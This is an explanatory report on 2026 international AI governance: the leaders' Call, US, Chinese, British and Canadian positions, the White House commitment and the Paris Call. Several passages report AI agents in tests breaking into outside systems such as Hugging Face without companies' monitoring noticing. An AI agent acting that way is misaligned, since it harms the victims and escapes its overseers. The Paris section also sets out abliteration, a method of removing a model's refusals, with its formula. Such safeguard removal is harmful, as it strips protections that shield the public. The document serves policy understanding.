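The UN's summary of the general debate records no formal step by the Assembly towards an international AI institution. Any setback was limited, because leaders use the debate to make speeches, and delegations negotiate resolutions afterwards. They do most of this work between October and December in six committees, where every member state has a seat. The signatories could have proposed a draft resolution there, perhaps in the committee on disarmament and international security or the one on economic and financial affairs.

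The Assembly also had to appoint Guterres's successor, who would take over on 1 January 2027. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation, so the United States could block anyone it thought too supportive of global control of AI.

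## Why did the United States, China and the United Kingdom not sign?

Only the American absence is easy to explain. President Donald Trump's government opposes international rules on AI and said so several times that autumn. China says it wants countries to govern AI through the UN, and Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement, so both countries had some reason to sign.

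None of the three is known to have explained its absence. Stanciuc listed them among the missing AI powers on 22 September but reported no reasons. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign, so the evidence does not show that any of them refused. Støre said he was in touch with many colleagues and that progress depended heavily on the United States and China, but he did not say he had approached Trump, Burnham or China's President, Xi Jinping. With only a week to gather names, Støre may not have asked Washington because he expected it to decline.

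The three governments don't usually act together on such statements. All three endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when Joe Biden was the American president. China signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not.

### What Trump said in September

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed global governance of AI in the Security Council. This opposition predated the Call, as Kratsios had told the Council much the same in September 2025.

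Trump also disagrees with the leaders about the danger. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a report on Xi's visit to Washington that week. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) says he promised on 29 September that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said. He described the competition with China as a race with no "second place", and said he had not wanted to do anything with China on AI because the United States was ahead.

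The same day, he signed an executive order telling the federal government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Görgen points out that the order defines the new term exactly as the law already defines the old one. So when Trump and his officials talk about "super intelligence" or "SI", they mean AI in general, including today's chatbots, not a future system far more capable than people.

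### The White House commitment of 29 September

Trump also had AI executives to lunch that day, and they signed a one-page commitment that he called "morally binding". Besides Trump, the signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The press reports together describe four voluntary steps for each company:

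1. Set up internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. Give a team the job, and enough authority, to stop models from getting into systems they should not enter.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Form a committee of the company's own board to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

These steps are closer to the Call than Trump's speeches suggest.

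| | The Call's request to companies | The White House commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who backed it at the start | Leaders and ministers from twenty countries, and the Commission President | Trump and executives of six companies |
| Rules inside the company | Transparent safety protocols | Internal controls and a responsible team |
| Outside check | Independent evaluation of the risks | External audit of the controls |
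| Testing before release | Mandatory | Not one of the four steps |
| Who receives the results | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None |

The American document is stronger than the Call in two ways. Companies that build frontier models signed it, and it specifies who must read the auditor's report. But an auditor of controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, while the kind of evaluator the Call describes assesses how dangerous the model is. A company could pass the audit with a model that is dangerous in a way the company's procedures don't cover.

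Financial auditors of listed American companies also report to a committee of directors. But their opinion on the accounts is public, a separate body inspects the auditors, and the securities regulator can punish a company that misleads its investors. The AI commitment includes the board committee but not the other three safeguards. If an auditor finds that nobody is watching a model's internet traffic during tests, the auditor tells the directors, who can fix the problem or decide that a fix would delay a release by too much. Even if they decide not to fix it, no public authority receives the report, as Görgen notes, and the company has no duty to tell the hospitals and websites that its agents might break into.

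Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name somebody to oversee the agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be. For misuse of AI, Trump pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can pursue companies for deceiving consumers, one of the few ways American law can give a public promise some force.

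The companies' own checks had recently failed. According to Görgen, the OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring had gone unheeded said Brockman, who signed for the company, was the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

Even the signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the document a start, and Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to the document, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. They also quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that the country should put "so much faith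 in self-policing".

### The case against global rules

The administration's best argument is that a global rule adopted now could hold back the United States while less open countries carried on. American companies are watched by journalists, courts, shareholders and employees who talk to the press. If the United States accepted an international limit on AI and one of its companies broke it, other countries would have a fair chance of finding out. They would find it much harder to catch a Chinese company, or a secret government project in any country, because most of the tools for checking what a data centre has computed are unfinished.

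This objection is serious if falling behind is itself dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Whoever has the most capable model can look for and repair flaws in hospitals' and banks' software before attackers with weaker models find them.

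Another argument concerns who should make the rules. Most UN members have no company near the frontier, so they would lose little if a rule delayed a new medicine or put an American firm out of business. Some censor the internet and would gain a say over what AI models may output. American voters couldn't remove an international agency whose AI policy they disliked, as they can a president.

Rules for AI also become outdated quickly. Johnson told reporters that the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology. If a single legislative chamber can't keep up, 193 governments probably can't either.

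The leaders asked for testing, not a slowdown, and the argument about obedience is much weaker against testing. If American companies were four months ahead of their Chinese rivals, a rule adding three weeks of testing before each release would cut their lead in released models to a little over three months. Later releases wouldn't shrink the lead further, because a company can train its next model while evaluators test the last one. If a rule instead halved the pace of American development while China's stayed the same, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone in eight months. If the United States is "leading by a lot", as its president says, it could accept a three-week delay.

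Bessent's argument about defence is also incomplete. Hugging Face found in July that having the best models at home does not help defenders if the models' restrictions hinder their work.

The remaining worry is that an institution that starts by setting standards could acquire powers later, and that a government that had helped to create it would find it awkward to object. This fear is reasonable and explains why Washington might reject even a text that only asks states to "explore" an institution. The United States could address it by joining the exploration and opposing powers it dislikes, whereas staying out would leave other countries to write the first draft.

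In practice the administration accepts government control of frontier AI. In June its Commerce Secretary suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and on 16 November his department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Both measures limited what companies could sell, which is hard to reconcile with a promise never to "stifle" the technology but consistent with the view that only the US government should control American AI.

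### Bills in Congress

Many American politicians want more regulation of frontier AI than the White House does. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is stricter than anything in the Call. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Some of the pressure for legislation comes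 from the industry. Görgen reports that Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate's Republican leader the day before the White House lunch.

### China agrees with the principle

Xi said in Washington in the week of the launch that AI must develop under human control, which is the Call's central idea. He had already called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

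China's foreign ministry had nevertheless dismissed the warnings about AI in mid-September. A government can want UN rules for AI and still think that American executives are exaggerating. But the Call cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives" as a reason for acting. If China had signed on 21 September, it would have endorsed warnings that its own ministry had dismissed a few days before. This may have been one obstacle, though no Chinese official is known to have mentioned it.

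The timing was also bad for China, because Xi's state visit to Washington, his first trip there in more than a decade, began two days after the launch. Chinese diplomats had little to gain from adding his name to a list his host would probably dislike. The Call also came from outside any forum where China has a vote. Two Nordic leaders, both from NATO countries, wrote it after a dinner for Europeans and presented it as finished. China has usually preferred to negotiate such texts at the UN, where it can count on the support of many developing countries.

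Mandatory testing is unlikely to have been China's main objection. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. However, the state runs that system, and much of it concerns what a model may say about politics. Independent evaluation by people with "sufficient access to assess risks" could bring foreign experts into Chinese laboratories if governments took the phrase seriously. China would probably find foreign access harder to accept than testing, and so would the United States.

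### The organisation China wants instead

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials said at the time that the organisation would help countries work together on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards.

The leaders' institution would set standards, as China's proposed organisation would, and the leaders share China's concern about the gap between countries. But China's proposal is mainly about spreading AI. Its 2025 outline gave the organisation no role in verifying what companies do or in calling governments together when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Kenya, for example, might look to Shanghai for training, cheap models and help with computing power, but it would look to the leaders' institution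 for a warning that a new model could break into its hospitals' computer systems.

For many governments the Shanghai offer is more attractive because it promises them something they can use straight away. It also suits China, whose developers release many of their best models for anyone to download. An organisation that spreads AI to poorer countries would spread those models too. Strict testing before release could hinder this, since nobody can recall a downloaded model if a later test finds a danger.

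Li's proposal fits less well with China's preference for the UN. An organisation that China founds and hosts would not be a UN body unless its members tied it to the UN. Other governments could also suspect it of serving Chinese interests, much as China may suspect the Call of serving European interests.

Having a plan of its own does not fully explain China's absence, however. Mark Carney had one too, and he signed the Call.

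### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain's absence is the strangest of the three, because Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, founded the first AI safety institute and coordinates the international network of such institutes. Its representative in the Security Council also spoke in favour of international cooperation two days after the launch.

The most obvious explanation for Britain not signing is Burnham's plan to broker a global AI agreement. According to Stanciuc, he said in the week of the launch that he wanted to do this while Britain holds the G20 presidency, which it takes over from the United States for 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump and Xi to agree to the same text. He might not want to have already signed a different one, especially one that raises the idea of a new international institution.

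Burnham's plan may have contributed to his decision, if he made one, but it can't have been enough by itself, because other leaders signed while negotiating something else. France led the G7's work on AI in 2026, and Støre hoped that an agreement there would include the United States. Macron therefore had nearly the same reason as Burnham not to sign, but France joined the Call within three days. Carney also signed while promoting a global body of his own. Unlike Macron in the G7, though, a British chairman of the G20 also has to win over China.

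Britain may also have found the Call too vague, since it leaves the proposed institution almost entirely undefined. When Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, under Burnham's predecessor Keir Starmer, the government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The complaint about national security applies less well to the Call, which is largely about dangerous abilities and break-ins.

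Britain's dependence on American companies may also have influenced its decision. Its AI Security Institute relies on their goodwill for early access to models, which gives the government a reason not to annoy Washington. But Canada signed, and it depends on American technology at least as much.

The demand for mandatory testing may have deterred Britain, but this explanation is weak too unless British ministers were unusually sensitive to criticism that they had no such law themselves. In July 2024 the British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. If Burnham had signed, members of Parliament could have asked him when Britain would require testing. The signatories in the EU did not face that question, because the AI Act already requires testing, but Norway and Canada signed without such a law.

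It is also possible that no British official made a deliberate choice about signing in the short time before the launch. That explains the UK's absence less well as time passes, because the leaders left the list open to new signatories.

The G20 plan had made little progress by early December. The United States had yet to host its own summit, due in Miami in the middle of the month, and Britain had not proposed a text. The plan's biggest problem is Trump's opposition to global regulation, which is already clear from his speeches. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block anything it regards as global regulation. Burnham might still get a narrower agreement, for instance on reporting incidents, because the United States and China have accepted something similar between themselves.

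### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the clearest result on AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China confirmed both in its own statement.

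A channel like this could be needed within hours of an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American addresses and couldn't tell whether a company had lost control of a test or the American military had begun an operation. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but only if the American government knew about the incident and China believed the message. The government might not know in time, since OpenAI took days to notice some of its agents' break-ins over the summer and missed others altogether. The public descriptions of the channel include no definition of an incident and no deadline for reporting one.

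The channel overlaps with the Call's request that governments share reports of serious safety incidents, but only two governments would use it. Other countries, such as Kenya or Norway, would learn of an incident only if one of those two governments chose to tell them.

The White House promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, whereas ABC News described a separate dialogue on AI. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That account comes from Bessent, whose wording varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

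These versions differ greatly. If an officer orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets, the first version would forbid it, but the last would allow it because a human launched the operation. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Any of Bessent's versions would go beyond that, but without a published text neither side can hold the other to any of them.

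BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal on AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not support this. According to EconoTimes, the ministry's account records Xi asking for coordination against AI risks and Trump calling for cooperation, but describes no specific safety mechanism. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips also continued. Bessent said after the meeting that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few.

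Trump's tone changed a little over the autumn. In September he saw no reason to do anything with China on AI. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His policy had hardly moved, though. In his next sentence he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "robust regulation" instead, which would also rule out strong American laws. "Globalist" is more likely to be right because it matches his speech at the UN.

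China still supports human control in principle but is not known to have joined the Call. Of the three, Britain has moved closest to the signatories in practice, through its November agreement with Norway, but it has not signed. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the Miami summit. The G20 presidency then passes to Burnham, along with the problem of finding a text that both Trump and Xi can accept.

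## What part has Canada taken?

Canada signed the Call at its launch. Prime Minister Mark Carney had his own proposal for a global body on AI, and has spent much of 2026 trying to make Canada less dependent on the United States without losing access to American models. When he signed, no Canadian law required the testing that the Call asks of companies.

### Why Canada's name counts

Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the first list. Canada also has more expertise in AI than most of the other signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of their work on neural networks in Toronto and Montreal, and that work led to today's models. In 2017 Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy, which pays for research institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024.

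*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) credits Canada with leading the G7's work on AI since 2018. Kirton wrote the paper for a friendly audience, at a lunch that Amazon Web Services helped to organise, but Canada did propose an international panel on AI with France in December 2018. The first Trump administration refused to join until May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, who now opposes global governance of AI, presented joining as a way to counter China. The initiative started work the next month as the Global Partnership on AI. It could advise governments and run research projects but had no power over companies, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. The US government has therefore changed its position on a Canadian AI initiative before, though joining that one required very little of it.

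Canada had more to lose than most signatories by annoying Washington, because the United States buys most Canadian exports. AP's *Macron and Carney to hold talks* (2026) reports that Trump's tariffs and his talk of making Canada the 51st state had pushed Carney's government towards Europe. A few days before the launch, Carney embraced the prospect of Canada becoming the European Union's first associate member. Two Nordic leaders had started the text and mostly European governments backed it, so signing it fitted this policy.

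### The June shutdown

In June, Canadians lost access to two Anthropic models. AP's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that an American order barred foreigners from using the models, which led Anthropic to suspend them for all customers. Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

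Carney, a former central banker, also compared reliance on a few powerful models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The comparison explains why adding suppliers may not be enough. Suppose a bank uses two AI suppliers, and each has a 5 percent chance of going offline in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of both going offline is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But if both suppliers are American and the most likely cause is a US government order that covers both, the chance is close to 5 percent. To be protected from such an order, the bank needs a supplier outside the United States.

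Canada had announced a plan earlier that month to help middle powers (influential states that are not among the leading powers) or like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The plan is mainly about supply, while the Call is about safety, and these aims can conflict because more developers near the frontier would mean more models to test. But a government that can turn to another model will find it easier to refuse one that its evaluators consider unsafe.

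Toronto-based Cohere is an obvious candidate to build such an alternative. AP reported that Cohere had bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha and wanted partnerships in every G7 country. In 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing power. If Canada later passed a testing law, it would be regulating a company it had helped to finance, which is a good reason for independent evaluators to do the testing.

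### Support for an American-led coalition

On 17 June, three days after Carney's warning about relying on a few models, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian-les-Bains. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States lead international cooperation on AI. Two unnamed people told CNBC (2026) that Carney agreed the United States could lead a coalition, and his office did not immediately respond to questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Carney seems to have been open to American leadership, but these reports do not show that Canada joined a coalition.

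Amodei's priorities included coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a common framework for controlling access to the most powerful models, according to Quartz (2026). Soon afterwards, reports emerged of a US-led "trusted partner" programme, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto discussed in its account of the summit. The programme appeals to Canada because a trusted partner might keep its access the next time the United States restricts a model. But if the United States decides who is trusted, Canada would still have the dependence that Carney had just complained about.

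A coalition like this could support parts of the Call by agreeing on tests and having members warn one another about incidents. Limits on chips and models would be harder to reconcile with the leaders' promise not to widen the gap between countries. China would also have little reason to accept standards from a group formed partly to keep chips away from it.

Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Trump and his officials also discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards that day. His attack on "globalist" schemes three months later is consistent with this if he objects to other countries writing the rules. By September, however, leaders and their aides were telling Zeff and colleagues that the United States was reluctant to address the risks. That may be why Carney was ready to start without Washington, which he had been willing to follow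 in June.

### Carney's "technology stability" body

Zeff and colleagues reported that by 23 September Carney had proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set "norms and constraints". The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. His comparison between AI models and banks suggests he thinks a failure at one company in either field can spread to many others before any single regulator understands it.

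The description of Carney's body is too short for a close comparison with the institution in the Call. Both would set standards of some kind. Carney's "constraints" sounds firmer than the leaders' "standards", since a constraint limits what somebody may do, while a standard can just describe good practice. But the leaders' institution would also enable verification and convene states. Without verification, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to Carney's constraints.

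Membership would be the hardest choice. If Carney copied the FSB's membership, the United States and China would both belong, as they should in a body meant to limit frontier AI. But only eight of the twenty countries that launched the Call are FSB members: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. Norway and Finland, which started the Call, would be left out, as would Kenya. The FSB consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). An AI body could do the same, but those it consulted would have much less say than members. A body made up of the Call's signatories would instead leave out the United States and China.

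The title of that release suggests that the FSB was already worried about frontier AI in August. It could handle part of the problem, since its members supervise the banks that AI agents might attack or that might all depend on the same model. But it has no expertise in biological weapons or elections. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November, Carney cited risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Only the economic risks fall clearly within the FSB's work, which is an argument for a separate body.

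EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), citing AFP, reported that in Shenzhen Carney also suggested starting by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Both ideas are close to the Call but more modest than "constraints". Governments could share lessons without agreeing on any limit, and a country that distrusts the proposed body could still take part.

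Carney had met China's President, Xi Jinping, the day before. The Canadian government said they agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but it named no coordinating body or timetable. The agreement is still useful to Canada, because a body modelled on the FSB needs China, and Xi had now accepted the general aim in a conversation with Carney, who was proposing the body. But Carney had also accepted, at least in principle, an American-led coalition whose proposed tasks included keeping advanced chips from China.

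### One Sunday in September

On Sunday 20 September, the day before the launch, Carney flew to Saint-Pierre and Miquelon for a working lunch with Emmanuel Macron, then returned to Ottawa to meet Jonas Gahr Støre.

AI was a small part of the public agenda on both occasions. Before the lunch, Macron talked about defence and securing Canadian gas for Europe, while Carney's office listed quantum computing, satellites and supercomputing among the technologies to discuss. Zeff and colleagues, however, reported that Carney and Macron discussed AI regulation on the islands. In Ottawa, reporters asked about Russian threats, and The Canadian Press' *Carney touts ‘right partnerships’ in Arctic* (2026) covered submarines and intelligence sharing but not AI. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (2026) begins with NATO, the Arctic and support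 for Ukraine.

These meetings, and Støre's text to Carney about the Call, followed months of work on AI between their governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met his Norwegian counterpart, Karianne Tung, at the India summit in February, and afterwards they issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026). In Oslo in March, Carney and Støre announced a partnership that included AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada.

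Canada and France had signed an agreement on the security of information by mid-June. Canada's Prime Minister presented it as help for defence contracts. Such agreements set rules for protecting another country's secrets, so it might also help the two governments exchange sensitive findings about AI models. That would be more useful in an emergency than a shared declaration.

### What Canada requires at home

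In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A minister could have ordered an audit, or stopped the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. In late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the government proposed amendments that would have required developers of general-purpose models to assess the risks and test their safeguards before release. The bill died in January 2025 when then Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

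Canada was left with a voluntary code from September 2023. Under the code, developers of advanced generative AI should test their systems by simulated attack and have outsiders audit those meant for the public before release. These measures are very close in substance to the Call's request to companies. Cohere signed the code, but companies that have not signed have no duty to follow it. The safety institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Canada was therefore still relying on voluntary testing when it asked for "mandatory" testing internationally.

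The 2024 federal budget gives some idea of the government's priorities. It set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, 40 times as much as for the safety institute, and C$5.1 million for an office to enforce the act that never passed.

In June 2025, soon after becoming minister, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI, while still protecting privacy. That was more than a year before the break-ins. His statement fits the government's 2025 policy better than its position in September 2026, when Carney signed the Call, which is largely a warning followed by requests for regulation.

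Critics had been pressing for a law before Carney signed. Ivey (2026), the business school of Western University in Ontario, published an account of a May workshop where one speaker argued that not regulating is itself a choice, with consequences that accumulate. She wanted Canada not to wait too long to settle its own position on how people should develop and use AI.

A better defence of the government is that Canada is badly placed to act alone. In June 2025 it dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A Canadian testing law would fall mainly on American companies and could provoke the same response. The companies could also delay releasing models in Canada, whose market is less than a tenth the size of the EU's. Canadians would then lose some of the access that Carney considers essential to sovereignty. Joint standards would reduce both risks,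 because the US government would find it harder to single out one country and companies would lose more business if they delayed releases in every country that adopted the standards.

That is a good reason to want the Call to succeed, and in November Canada put its name to another joint text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The same reason does less to justify having no testing law, since EU law already requires the largest developers to test their models. Canada could require them to give its safety institute the evidence they prepare for the EU, and to report any serious incident that affects Canadians. Trump might object even to that, but it would cost the companies little, and Canada would no longer be asking other governments for something it had not tried itself.

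## What have the signatory governments done since?

By early December 2026 the signatories had mostly followed the Call with further promises. The most detailed are in the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November. It goes further than the September text on incident warnings and on what happens inside a company before release, but it leaves out the international institution.

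### The meeting at the Élysée

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at his official residence on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part in person or by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

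The list of signatories changed within a day. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November listed the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch copy on Government.nl also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch copy listed nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian copy had a tenth, Sakana AI of Tokyo, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Neither copy explains the differences, which may be clerical.

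Only five of the twenty countries that launched the Call signed in Paris, along with France, which had joined a few days after the launch. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore were among those that did not sign. The European Commission, which was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins at the time, did not sign either. The organisers kept the list open, so not having signed by 10 November doesn't amount to a refusal.

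The Paris meeting included Britain and Japan, two of the countries most noticeably absent in September. Neither is known to have joined the Call, but both have now signed a text that credits the Call and several earlier meetings with helping to lay "the groundwork for concrete cooperation".

Of the six companies that signed the White House commitment in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. Google is the most important company that didn't, since it makes some of the strongest public models. Google and Meta both signed in Washington, so they don't object to voluntary commitments in general.

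### What the signatories promised

The first of three commitments is to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want it to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on models that act more independently or pursue aims their makers did not intend. The September call did not list any abilities to test for. This list gives evaluators a starting point, but it does not set the level at which an ability becomes unacceptable.

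In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, at every stage of a model's life. Those authorities are to oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators. How much this adds depends on the country. In the EU, the largest developers must already obey the AI Act, while Canada still relies on a voluntary code. The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test frontier models, and its government has not written most of the standards that the two leading American signatories have promised to follow.

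Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second phrase lets companies carry on much as before. For example, METR's existing agreement with Anthropic includes heavy redactions.

In a new promise about shutdowns, developers commit to having "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop the model operations they control, including during training and internal use. This covers the kind of test in which agents escaped over the summer. But a company can only use these mechanisms in time if it knows something is wrong, and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert about the Hugging Face break-in until the victim had announced it. The declaration also does not specify when a company must shut a model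 down.

A developer's control also ends when somebody downloads the model. Several of the companies in Paris release models for download, and they acknowledged the danger of *abliteration*, a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The person doing this runs the model on many harmful and harmless requests and records its internal activity for each as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a direction, *r*, that is associated with refusing. The person then edits the model so that it can no longer use that direction. If *r* has length 1 and *x* is the activity at some point in the model, the edit replaces *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*. This takes far less computing than training a model. The companies agreed on the need to address the risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but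 they did not promise any particular step.

Governments recognised that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but recognising this does not yet change any law. If an AI agent being tested in San Francisco broke into the systems of a hospital in Nairobi, the hospital might not know whom to sue or in which country.

The third commitment is to share information and set up early warning systems. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely news of serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm. Companies and governments would all exchange this news with one another. Including warning signs is an improvement, since the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of this exchange. They set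 no deadline and did not name anyone to receive the reports.

### Firmer in some places, weaker in others

| | The Call, September | The Paris Call, November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release | A common framework, and compliance with national standards throughout a model's life | Covers more stages, but "mandatory" is gone |
| Independent evaluation | Part of each company's protocol, with "sufficient access" | Developers support it where appropriate | Mostly weaker |
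| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Companies and governments share reports and warning signs | Broader |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers commit to having a way to do it | New |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments recognise a need for clearer law | New |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | Much weaker |

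Much of the difference probably comes from who signed. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders made requests of companies that had agreed to nothing. In Paris, the companies made promises in their own names. Those promises are worth more than the leaders' requests, but the companies had to agree to all of the wording first, which would explain why the part on outside evaluation has so many qualifications.

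The two versions of the Paris text also differ by one word. In the Canadian copy, participants agree on the urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy also list "verification". None of the three commitments sets out how states could check one another's compliance, so the extra word has little practical effect.

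In Paris the signatories weakened the proposal for an institution more than any other. In September the leaders had asked UN members to explore creating one. In Paris the signatories saw value in exploring whether a mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help, and what it might cover. They mentioned the UN only in connection with the Security Council's meeting on 23 September.

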